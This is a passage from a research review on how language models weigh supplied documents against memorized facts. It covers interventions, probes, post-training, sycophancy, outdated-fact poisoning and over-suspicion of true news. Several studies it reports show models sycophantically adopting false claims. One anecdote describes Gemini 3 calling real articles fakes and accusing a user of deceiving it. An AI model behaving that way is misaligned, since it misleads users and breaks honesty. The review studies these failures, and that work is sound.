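| Llama2-7B | PH3 | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| Llama2-7B | JuICE with one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
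| Llama2-7B | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

JuICE can also push a model towards the document. On five datasets where the document's answer counted as correct, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% for Gemma and from 34.9% to 66.6% for Llama2.

The results for coherent passages also show that a model still stores the true fact when it follows a false passage. Without JuICE, the models almost never gave the true answer, and with it they were about as accurate as they had been with no false text. The researchers chose the heads using only facts about capital cities, so the intervention could not have supplied the name of a book's author, which must have come from the model's weights.

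The gains were smaller in some newer models. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, compared several methods on four models with post-training, using passages with swapped names. JuICE raised the rate of memorized answers from 32.8% to 78.4% in Gemma-2-9B, but only from 46.5% to 53.3% in Qwen3-8B. (Their table credits JuICE and PH3 to each other's inventors, so the figures may belong to the other method. PH3's are lower for both models.)

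### Signs of a conflict

Researchers can also test whether the network's activity reveals a conflict before the model answers, without changing the network. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, used *probes*, simple classifiers that take the network's internal numbers as input. They gave Llama3-8B passages that either supported or contradicted the answer it gave without a document. They then trained a probe at each layer to distinguish the two cases, using the activity at the last word of the prompt.

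In the early layers, the probes did no better than chance. Their accuracy began to rise at around layer 8, peaked at about 90% around layer 14, and then fell slightly towards the final layer. Llama2-7B showed the same trend.

A second set of probes predicted which answer the model would give once a passage contradicted it. These improved until layer 16. From about layer 20 to layer 30, a smaller share of the numbers accounted for most of the activity when the model followed the passage than when it answered from memory. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the network detects the conflict first and then chooses a source. The gap of about two layers is weak evidence for this order, because the network may make the choice at a different layer from the one where a probe works best.

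Activity in the feed-forward layers may also indicate when a model is relying on memory. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied cases where an accurate passage contradicts the wrong answer a model gives without it. They measured the share of feed-forward units active in each layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct as it produced a response. Some middle-to-late layers were more active when the response contradicted the passage than when it agreed. Reducing the activity of those layers made contradicting responses less likely, which suggests that the layers help produce them.

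However, the extra activity might accompany mistakes or difficult questions, whether or not the model is ignoring a document. Huang and colleagues sorted closed-book answers by whether they agreed with the passage. Because the passages were accurate, the answers that contradicted them were wrong and the others were right. The result also fits poorly with the finding that switching off late feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL had little effect, although the two studies used different models and altered the layers in different ways.

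### Does the model know that the document is false?

Even if a probe can detect a conflict with 90% accuracy, that does not by itself show that the model knows the document is false and repeats it anyway.

Zhao and colleagues trained their probe to separate passages that contradict the model's memory from passages that support it. The probe could do this perfectly without any information about whether the passage or the memory is wrong.

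The probe may not depend on a comparison with memory. The main results come from passages with swapped names, so a probe could reach high accuracy partly by detecting that a name does not fit the surrounding text. A reader who knew nothing about the subject might notice the same mismatch.

A successful probe also does not prove that the network uses the information. The classifier is a separate program that learns to find a pattern, and later layers may not use that pattern. To test this, researchers would have to remove or alter the pattern and see whether the answer changes, which the probing study did not do.

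Intervening on attention heads changes the model's answers, but there is little evidence that these heads respond to whether a statement is true. The head that Yu and colleagues studied promoted place names, and the two heads in GPT-2 small suppressed a word that appeared in the prompt. They might suppress that word even if it were the correct answer.

Lou and colleagues' own results support a similar conclusion. They averaged the residual stream at the last word over many questions, once with a contradicting passage and once without, and took the difference as a direction. Adding this direction at one layer of Gemma-2-9B raised the share of memorized answers from 32.8% to 80.9%, and subtracting it raised the share that matched the passage from 52.6% to 65.4%. Steering models towards the prompt with a direction learned from these simple contradictions also helped them use retrieved documents,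 remember long conversations and follow explicit rules. A general tendency to use information in the prompt would explain all these effects, while a judgement that a document is false would not explain why models became better at following rules.

JuICE supports the weaker claim that a model can still hold the true answer in its weights while repeating a false one. To recognize the document as false, the model would also have to treat its memory as more reliable than the document in that case. Similarly, a person can remember an old phone number while reading a new one without concluding that the new one is wrong.

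A better test would use both true and false documents that all contradict the model's closed-book answer. If a probe could separate the true documents from the false ones on new subjects, and removing the signal it relied on made the model accept more of the false ones, that would be good reason to say the model had judged them false. These studies' data are poorly suited to this test because Huang and colleagues used only accurate passages that contradicted the model, while the other experiments used mainly false ones.

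## Does post-training make models defer to documents, and is this sycophancy?

Post-training could teach a model to defer to documents in two ways. Instruction tuning includes many tasks whose correct response comes from a supplied text, so the model may learn that supplied text is usually right. Preference training may also reward agreement, because people tend to like responses that agree with them. A model that has learned to agree with its user might also agree with whatever documents the user supplies, and this deference would be a form of sycophancy.

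A model could have learned to copy from its context in pretraining, so a high rate of following false documents doesn't show that post-training or sycophancy is the cause. Testing one model before and after each stage of training would give better evidence, as would attributing the same false claim to the user in one prompt and to a document in another. To show that preference training in particular is responsible, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ only in that step.

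### What pretraining teaches

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They wrote all the text themselves, so they could change one property of it at a time. They then showed each model a biography with altered details and asked about those details.

When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to use a text about someone unfamiliar. It learned both when documents described each person twice in different words, since it could predict the second description from the first. But it then followed the altered biographies even when it knew the facts well.

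This changed when 1% of the details in the opening description were wrong. The model followed the context early in training but later came to prefer its memory. It also became worse at using texts about unfamiliar people, ending at 31.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 84.0% when some people appeared in the training data far more often than others, as they do in real text. That model relied on memory for the most common people and on the context for the rarest. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing all repetition and imbalance from training data could make a model worse at handling conflicts.

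Real models showed a similar pattern. Across versions of the Pythia models saved during pretraining, the preference for context rose early and then gave way to a preference for memory, most strongly in the larger models. By the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the memorized answer in 86.8% of conflicts and the context's answer in 5.3%. For Olmo-7B, another open model, the figures were 55.1% and 38.9%.

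### What instruction tuning changes

After instruction tuning on Tulu, a public dataset, Pythia-6.9B and Olmo-7B both mostly followed the context. Pythia gave the context's answer 77.7% of the time and the memorized answer 18.3% of the time. For Olmo, the figures were 71.6% and 21.4%. This is strong evidence that post-training can produce deference without any preference ratings.

The effect can weaken if the tuning continues. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested three models during instruction tuning, using texts that contradicted what the models knew. When they tuned Llama2-7B on Tulu, the share of answers that followed the context rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data. Scores on standard tests kept improving long after the fall began, so the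 model was not getting worse overall.

The researchers looked for the cause by removing different examples from Alpaca, another instruction dataset:

- **Examples that mention countries or their capitals (5% of the data).** The model's tendency to follow false statements about capitals still rose and fell, so newly memorized facts were not the cause.
- **Examples with no supplied text (about 70%).** The fall still occurred, so a shortage of tasks with documents was not the cause either.
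- **The 25% of examples whose responses the model could best predict without the supplied text.** The fall almost disappeared.

Goyal and colleagues therefore blame examples in which the text repeats facts the model has already learned. If the question is which country Lionel Messi plays for and the text is an overview of his career, the model can answer from either the text or memory. Early in training, most of the model's errors are on examples where it needs the text, so training pushes it to use the text. After that, more of the remaining error comes from examples like the Messi one, and the model can reduce that error by relying on memory. The researchers prove that this happens in a simplified one-layer transformer.

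This is consistent with the results for Pythia and Olmo, which compare only the start and end of tuning, since Llama2-7B also ended slightly above where it started. But it means two models tuned on the same data could differ in how much they defer because one trained for longer.

The mix of training examples also affects how much models rely on documents. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that training with supplied texts made models rely more on such texts and less on memory. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that adding more text to the training examples made Qwen3 models more accurate when a later document was helpful, but generally less accurate when it was wrong. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at using information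 from the user when the prompt was in chat format. The 2024 version of that paper links the loss to how few examples in three common datasets depend on supplied text. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training made memorized answers less common in Qwen3 models, by 12.7 percentage points on average, but more common in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, by 20.9 points. Differences in training may also explain this contrast.

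### Documents in the user's turn

If instruction tuning teaches a model to trust its user, it should increase a false document's influence more when the document appears in a user turn than in an assistant turn. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four open models, before and after tuning, by putting a false paragraph either in a user turn or in a turn labelled as the assistant's. The table shows how often each model chose the false answer on Natural Questions items it had answered correctly without the paragraph.

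| Model | User turn, before tuning | User turn, after tuning | Assistant turn, before tuning | Assistant turn, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 77.3% | 66.4% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% | 92.4% | 65.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 84.3% | 62.4% | 82.9% |

Han and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts a model's susceptibility from the assistant's turn to the user's. On these questions, only Llama-3-8B showed that shift. The other three models became more susceptible to the false paragraph in both turns, but more so in the user's.

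The prompt also told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document". Instruction tuning makes models better at following instructions, so a tuned model could choose the planted answer more often without trusting the document any more than before.

### The same claim from a user and from a document

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that developed JuICE, compared the two sources directly in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen3 families on 1,221 common-sense questions and 1,319 arithmetic word problems, all multiple-choice. They told the models to reply with only a letter and, in the main experiment, did not tell them which source to use.

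Each question came in 13 versions. One had no added claim, four had a right or wrong claim from either a user or a document, and eight had a claim from each source, in either order. The "documents" were single sentences. For a question about where revolving doors serve as a security measure, the user's wrong claim was "The answer is department store, I assume", and the document's ended with "documents say". The experiment therefore tests the effect of attributing a claim to documents, not the effect of supplying a passage with evidence.

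The researchers measured each source's influence with a logistic regression, which models the log odds of a correct answer:

log [p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β_P P + δ_U U + β_U U U⁺ + δ_D D + β_D D D⁺

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and P is 1 if the model was right with no added claim and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if a user's claim is present, and U⁺ is 1 if that claim is correct. D and D⁺ are the same for a document's claim. A correct claim from a user multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(δ_U + β_U), and one from a document multiplies them by e^(δ_D + β_D). These multipliers are *odds ratios*, and the user-to-document ratio is the user's divided by the document's. A value below 1 means the document has more influence.

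For GPT-4o-mini on the common-sense questions, the odds ratios were 12.13 for users and 18.36 for documents, a ratio of 0.66. The practical difference is smaller than that ratio makes it seem. If the model had a 50% chance of answering correctly with no claim, a correct claim from a user would raise that chance to about 92%, and a correct claim from a document would raise it to about 95%.

The ratio was below 1 in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and dataset, and its average was 0.895. After post-training, the average fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. The fall in Qwen3 came entirely from the common-sense questions, where the average went from 1.01 to 0.73. On the arithmetic problems, it rose from 0.89 to 0.95.

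The ratio uses only the effects of correct claims, so it doesn't measure how easily a source misleads a model. Li and colleagues measured that separately. When models were initially right, they kept their answer against a wrong document in about 31% of cases and against a wrong user in about 41%. When they were initially wrong, they accepted a correct answer from a document 90% of the time and from a user 87% of the time. So most models accepted correct and incorrect claims alike, although fine-tuning on a mixture of such cases made two of them more selective.

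The wording may explain part of the preference for documents. In the common-sense questions, the user "assumes" or "reckons" while documents "state" or "indicate", and Kumar and Chopra found that hedged suggestions changed fewer answers. In the arithmetic problems, the user's claims often had firmer verbs, such as "calculate", and the ratio was about the same, so hedging is probably not the whole explanation. In a second set of prompts, both sources made the same claim, which was more detailed and repeated words from the question. The ratio rose to 0.97 for the common-sense questions and 0.99 for arithmetic, so the preference nearly disappeared.

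Post-training also did not make these models more deferential overall. When faced with a wrong claim, they kept 42% of their correct answers on the arithmetic problems, up from 16% before post-training, and 35% on the common-sense questions, up from 34%. The lower ratio means only that documents gained influence relative to users. Perhaps these results differ from those of Han and colleagues because the prompts did not tell the models to use the document. Post-trained models that reason before answering are also much better at arithmetic, so they can check a claim by working out the answer.

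### Is deference to documents a kind of sycophancy?

Most of these models followed a document's claims more than the user's, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they deferred mainly to please the user. But this doesn't rule out sycophancy, because the document's sentence also arrived in the user's message, and someone who pastes an article into a chat may seem to believe it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They took exam questions that each model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. They attributed the claim to different sources, including the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work and a lookup tool.

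The models followed false claims from every kind of source. They followed a source that seemed credible far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user somewhat more often than a neutral third party. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. A user who reported the result of a lookup tool influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself, so the supposed origin of the information mattered more than who delivered it.

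The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to win the user's approval. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that the models agree only when the user will see the answer. It is weaker evidence against sycophancy as a habit, because a model rewarded for agreeing during preference training might keep agreeing no matter who reads the answer.

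Models that followed the user less also followed reliable sources less. In a test where the suggested answer was right half the time, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 78% of cases and a trustworthy source's in 98%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21% and 27%. Instructions against sycophancy that mentioned only the user also made models less likely to accept answers from reliable sources. In open models, removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources, but left most other abilities largely intact.

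Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is one result of a general process by which models update their answers from the context. On this view, deference to documents and deference to users have the same cause, and it would be misleading to call deference to documents a form of deference to users. The user's apparent endorsement could still add to a document's influence. Researchers could measure this by keeping the document fixed while the user vouches for it, doubts it or says nothing about it.

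### Studies of preference training

The effects of post-training described so far don't isolate preference training, because post-trained models differ from base models in several ways at once. Research on sycophancy has the same problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that preference training increases sycophancy as mostly observational. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that score highly on a reward learned from people's preferences.)

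The paper also offers a theory, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes. If the people comparing responses favour agreement, the learned reward can favour it too. Whether training then makes the model more agreeable depends on the covariance between agreement and reward among the responses it already gives, which is roughly whether its agreeable responses tend to score higher. The same reasoning could apply to documents. If raters check responses against the supplied text rather than the facts, responses that repeat the text's errors would score higher, and training would make them more common.

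*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of preference training. Gupta and Gupta trained copies of one small Qwen model in nine ways and tested them on 1,089 facts that the original model knew. Among replies that gave either the memorized answer or the context's answer, the original followed the context 55.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples that were mostly conflicts raised this to 62.0%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better, raised it to 64.6%. Five versions of a reinforcement learning method called GRPO added at most 3.6 points, and the version that directly rewarded the context's answer added only 0.8 points.

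The effect of DPO was much larger on questions like those in its training data. Across five models, 36% to 59% of replies followed the context before DPO, and 94% to 98% did afterward. DPO seems to have strengthened a mechanism the models already had. In the small Qwen model, seven of the eight attention heads that most affected whether it followed the context were the same before and after training. Subtracting a pattern of activity found in the original model removed most of the gain.

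These experiments show that preference training can make a model defer to documents when the preferred responses follow the context, but not that ordinary human ratings have this effect. The training methods also differed in their data and amount of training, and all the models had already been instruction-tuned.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested published versions of OLMo-2-7B from each stage of training on recalling information from their context. The model failed in 194 of 400 attempts before post-training, 58 after instruction tuning, 49 after DPO and 48 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The test involved no conflict with memory, so it measures how well the model can use a text rather than whether it accepts a text that contradicts what it learned. Still, together with the large changes in Pythia and Olmo after instruction tuning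 alone, these results make instruction tuning a better-supported cause of deference than preference training. A direct test of preference training would take a model that has had only instruction tuning, train it on ordinary human ratings, and compare its responses to true and false documents before and after.

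## Can a model tell an updated fact from a false one?

Suppose a model learned in training that the baseball player Juan Soto plays for the San Diego Padres. One document states that he joined the New York Mets in 2025, and another that he joined the Chicago White Sox. Only the first is true, but both contradict the model's memory in the same way. Knowing a fact well helps a model reject a false document only while the fact still holds. Once the fact has changed, the model can't tell a true update from a fabrication from memory alone.

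The effect is large in FutureBench. Lai and Huang asked six models about events before their cutoffs, and also asked 1,802 questions about events after them, from November 2024 to April 2026. With no passage, the models answered at most 10% of the later questions correctly. When the instructions allowed both sources, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer for 92.0% of the false passages about later events, compared with 42.7% for earlier ones. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 33.9% to 80.5%. Accuracy with true passages changed much less, falling from 92.3% to 86.9% for GPT-5.1 and staying at about 86% for o4-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted the passage's answer less often than either model, but it did so at the same rate, 71.6%, for false and true passages.

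The two sets of questions differ in topic and difficulty, so the cutoff may not explain the whole increase. The models probably had no old answer about many of the later events, so the passages had nothing to contradict.

Someone who had been out of touch for a year would have the same problem, but could use other clues:

- The current date. The more time has passed since the cutoff, the more facts will have changed. A model has no clock, so the software around it has to supply the date.
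- The date of the document. A document written after the cutoff can report a change the model missed, while an older one may itself be out of date.
- The kind of fact. Players change teams, but birthplaces stay the same.
- The plausibility of the change. A baseball player is more likely to join another baseball team than a cricket club.
- The source. A team's own website is better evidence than an anonymous post.

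The FutureBench passages name no source, and nearly all the false answers were designed to be plausible, so a human reader would also have struggled to tell them from updated facts.

To use the dates, a model also needs some idea of where its own knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues found three such boundaries in Mixtral-8x22B. Refusal rates on questions about later events ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that doesn't refuse may state its old knowledge as current. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, for example, it might reply that he is still alive as of 2025, which was true until March of that year.

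### Facts that change and facts that don't

Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026), in *When Facts Change*, tested whether models use the third of these clues, the kind of fact. They took two sets of facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. One contained 2,380 facts that changed during 2025, such as a player's team or the holder of an office. The other, about the same size, contained facts that never change, such as a person's birthplace or native language. EvoWiki, a similar dataset, had counted a fact as stable if it did not change between 2021 and January 2024, even if it could change later.

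For each fact, a language model generated a plausible false answer, such as another team in the same league, then wrote one short passage supporting the true answer and one supporting the false answer. The passages can be true or false and the facts changeable or fixed, which gives four combinations. In two of them, whether the fact can change should determine whether the tested model accepts the passage. It should accept a true passage that reports a player's new team, because players move and its training data may be out of date. It should reject a false passage that gives a different birthplace if it knows the real one, because birthplaces don't change.

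The researchers tested eight open models, all but one with a cutoff before 2025. The prompt told the models to evaluate the passage critically and decide whether to answer from it or from memory. The table shows the results for the six that write out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Changed fact, true passage: gave the new answer | Stable fact, false passage: gave the false answer | Stable fact, false passage: gave the true answer |
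|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 68.0% | 76.4% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.2% | 94.0% | 5.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 78.5% | 91.3% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 80.5% | 87.2% | 11.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 58.6% | 27.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.7% | 57.8% | 33.6% |

The models that accepted the most true updates (first column) also tended to accept the most false claims about stable facts (second column). A model that made good use of how changeable a fact is would accept the updates often and the false claims rarely. Only GPT-OSS-120B accepted the updates more often than the false claims, and only by about 6 percentage points.

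The second column includes facts the models didn't know, which makes them look worse than they were. With no passage, GPT-OSS-120B answered 57.0% of the stable questions correctly and Qwen-3-8B 42.8%. Knowing that birthplaces never change doesn't help a model that doesn't know where someone was born. But the false passages also overrode much of what the models did know, since correct answers fell to 33.6% for GPT-OSS-120B and 11.4% for Qwen. Wallat and colleagues also report that knowing the answer had little effect on whether a model accepted a passage.

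The first column has a similar complication. GPT-OSS-120B failed to give the new answer in 36.3% of cases, but its reply matched its closed-book answer in only 19.1% of cases. So at least about half of its failures were not caused by the model repeating what it had memorized. This fits Kortukov and colleagues' earlier finding that models rarely repeat an old mistake when a genuine document corrects it.

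### Reasoning about change without acting on it

Wallat and colleagues used another language model to search the models' written reasoning for cases where a model judged whether the fact could change and used that judgement to settle the conflict. Its labels matched human labels 94% of the time. Such reasoning appeared in 3% to 36% of responses about changed facts, depending on the model, and in at most 1.3% of responses about stable facts. Whether the supplied passage was true or false made almost no difference to these rates. The models sometimes accepted a passage because the fact might have changed, but they almost never rejected one on the grounds that the fact was stable.

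The researchers then split the reasoning into three steps and checked 1,000 responses of each kind from two models.

| Step | Qwen-3-8B, stable fact, false passage | Qwen-3-8B, changed fact, true passage | GPT-OSS-120B, stable fact, false passage | GPT-OSS-120B, changed fact, true passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the conflict with memory | 16.8% | 10.2% | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| Judged whether the fact can change | 16.9% | 29.4% | 79.0% | 90.9% |
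| Used that judgement to accept or reject the passage | 3.1% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 62.9% |

They conclude that the failure depends on model size. The small model usually doesn't notice a conflict. The large one gets further but often doesn't use its reasoning in the answer. With stable facts, GPT-OSS-120B considered whether the fact could change in 79.0% of responses but used the result in only 3.5%. For example, it might observe that birthplaces are permanent and still give the false birthplace from the passage.

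The evidence is stronger for the last step than for the first. Wallat and colleagues describe conflict detection as "largely solved" in larger models, although GPT-OSS-120B noticed only 42.3% of the conflicts. One possible defence of that description is that the model had answered half of the stable questions in this sample wrongly without a passage. If a model only notices conflicts with facts it knows, 42.3% is close to the most it could achieve. The comparison is also between two models from different developers, so size may not explain the difference.

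Wallat and colleagues also tried to make the models reason about change more often. One prompt gave the current date and the model's cutoff. Another also asked the model to emphasize whether the answer changes over time. With the second prompt, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about change in about 60% of responses about changed facts, up from 20%. Its accuracy on those facts rose from 63.7% to 74.5%, and GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 51.5% to 71.6%. The other four models gained less or not at all.

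For stable facts, the prompts barely helped. GPT-OSS-120B still followed 57.5% of the false passages, and GPT-OSS-20B followed slightly more than before. So the reminder made some models more likely to accept a document, but no better at choosing which ones to accept.

When the prompt gave no date for the passage, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about change in 28.1% of responses about changed facts. The figure rose to 35.6% when the prompt dated the passage to 2023, but fell to 20.2% when it gave the date as 2025, even though 2025 was after the model's cutoff and so gave the best reason to expect a change. Qwen showed the same pattern. Perhaps an old date gives a model a reason to question the passage, whereas it accepts a recent passage without comment.

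All these measurements are based on what a model writes before it answers, and that text may not describe how the model reaches its answer. If it doesn't, prompting the model to reason more about whether a fact has changed would lengthen the explanation without affecting the answer.

### Are changeable facts easier to overwrite?

According to co-author Augenstein, the earlier dataset DynamicQA (Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) contains static facts with one possible answer, temporal facts that change over time, and disputable facts whose answer depends on one's viewpoint. The researchers gave models passages with altered answers and used a measure based on the persuasion score to see how far each passage shifted the probabilities of the model's answers.

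Passages had more influence on facts that never change than on facts that change regularly. The researchers had expected the reverse, because the training text would contain several different answers for a changeable fact, leaving it less settled in memory and perhaps easier to overwrite. Changeability was the most consistent sign of resistance across the models. A user wants the opposite behavior, with the model updating the name of a prime minister and keeping the date of a battle.

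Part of this result could come from the way such scores work. Suppose a passage raises the probability of its answer to 90%, and there is only one rival answer. The original persuasion score for that rise is about 3.8 nats if the answer started at 1%, but only 0.8 if it started at 30%. A model that has read several answers to a changeable question may already give the new one some probability, so reaching the same final probability would count as less persuasion. Wallat and colleagues counted answers instead, and found that models accepted false passages about stable and changed facts at similar rates. Neither study found models more willing to accept a new answer when the fact is changeable, as they should be.

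### True news that a model treats as fake

A model can also be too suspicious of true information. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. In his account, which *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes, the model would not accept that it was 2025. When he showed it articles, images and search results, it called them fakes, accused him of using generative AI to trick it, and listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that the model claimed it was still 2024.

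Karpathy then realized that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. The model believed articles from its own search after rejecting similar ones from Karpathy, which suggests that how it received them mattered, although one conversation is weak evidence. He also thought he might have had an early version with a "stale system prompt" (out-of-date standing instructions), so the model may have lacked the correct date.

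Giving the model the correct date did not always help. The same review describes how the writer Alice Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The instructions gave the date as 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated this as a future date and the newsletter as fiction. Nothing in its edits showed this. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), a user describes similar reasoning in February 2026 with search switched on. When asked who leads the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that the news results looked like "alternate reality or satire", then gave the correct name. The user found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

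These anecdotes involve only one model, but they contrast with the experiments on changeable facts. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning often identified a fact as permanent, but its answer still followed a passage that changed it. Gemini's reasoning questioned whether real news was true, but its answers usually followed the news anyway.

Some widely reported denials of real news have a different cause. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that he had not been captured. Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims came from misinformation. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT about the capture two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (CJR, 2026) therefore attributes the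 denials to unreliable decisions about when to search. ChatGPT had no document to reject, so the case doesn't show how it would have treated one.

### How often do models call real news fake?

Two studies from 2026 measured this kind of suspicion directly. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed four models passages of financial news, one at a time, and asked them whether each was fabricated. Some passages were genuine and some were invented, and all the news was too recent for the models to know.

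| Model | Genuine passages called fabricated | Invented passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.7% | 100% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 91.8% |
| Average of the four | 45.7% | 97.9% |

The high figures for invented passages are less useful when such passages are rare. If one news passage in 100 were invented, a system with the average rates would flag about 46 of every 100 passages, and only about 2% of those flags would be correct.

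When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of five passages was invented, the models picked the right one 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So the models could rank passages by how suspicious they were, but they were far too quick to call one fake. One language model wrote all the invented articles, so its style may have helped the models spot them.

The models' suspicion also depended on the task. When asked to make a forecast from the same material, they questioned the invented event in only 4% to 6% of their explanations. Asking a model whether an article is real is therefore a poor way to predict how much it will rely on that article in another task.

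The second study, *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), asked models whether references to scientific papers were genuine. A reference contains much less information than a document. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real references in the main set, which mostly covers papers from 2021 to 2023, and 75.9% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the twelve models wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the references to newer papers. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have later training cutoffs, flagged only 7.3% and 12.0%.

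The later models may be better at allowing for papers they have never seen, or they may have seen these papers in training. The researchers could not fully separate the two explanations. Reminding models of their cutoff reduced false alarms, but mostly because the models then declined to judge.

### Documents older than the model's knowledge

Search tools also return old pages, so a model that knows the current answer may retrieve a document that was correct when it was written. In the United States, for example, courts deferred for decades to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws, until the Supreme Court ended this in 2024. A legal guide from 2020 would describe the old rule accurately but mislead someone asking about the law today.

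Ahmed, Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. For each, they used dated official sources to write short statements of the old and new positions. They counted a failure only when a model answered correctly with no document but wrongly when given the statement of the old position.

When a neutral label gave the document's year, the old statement overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, on about 50 questions each. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their knowledge. These higher rates partly measure instruction-following, so the rates with the neutral label better show how models treat an old document. With the instruction to follow the document, rates across four open models ranged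 from 17% in software to 91% in medicine.

The models followed up-to-date statements in 97% to 100% of trials. Without a document, accuracy on recent medical reversals was 61% for a small Qwen model, 76% for GPT-4o and 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, though all three were at or near 100% on reversals from years before. Distrusting every document would therefore have protected some correct answers but also kept many outdated ones.

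To test whether models use dates, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, keeping the old statement, question and answer options the same. The old advice was still valid on one date and had lapsed by the other. This alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less.

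When the prompt includes the end date, a model only has to compare two dates. Otherwise, it has to recall when the advice changed, which it can't get from the document's date or the current date. Some of the attention heads that affected these answers also contributed to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, which is consistent with this explanation. The large models could therefore apply an expiry date given in the prompt, but they rarely worked one out themselves.

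Most documents don't have an expiry date, because writers rarely know when the information will go out of date. Search software can still rank newer pages higher. In tests with GPT-4o and a small Qwen model on medical and legal questions, ranking pages by both relevance and recency reduced the errors from old documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when the pages had no dates, and wrong dates could push outdated pages to the top.

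## Can an instruction settle which source the model uses?

A user who knows which source is better can tell the model to use it. "Answer only from this document" suits questions about a contract, and "use your own knowledge" suits checking an article that may be wrong. Both instructions have worked well on single false sentences. When told to use its own knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected most of the false sentences it otherwise accepted. In his second study, Jeripity Venkata told eight models to answer only from the document. They gave the document's false answer 95% to 99% of the time and never kept their own answer.

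With whole passages, Sun and colleagues found that both instructions failed much more often.

### The same conflict in five tasks

They started from two datasets in which real sources support different answers to the same question, one of them Wan and colleagues' collection of contested questions. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it passed their check for a consistent belief, described earlier. This left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B, a small open model.

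Each question then came with one of three kinds of passage:

- **Agreeing.** A real passage that supports the model's answer.
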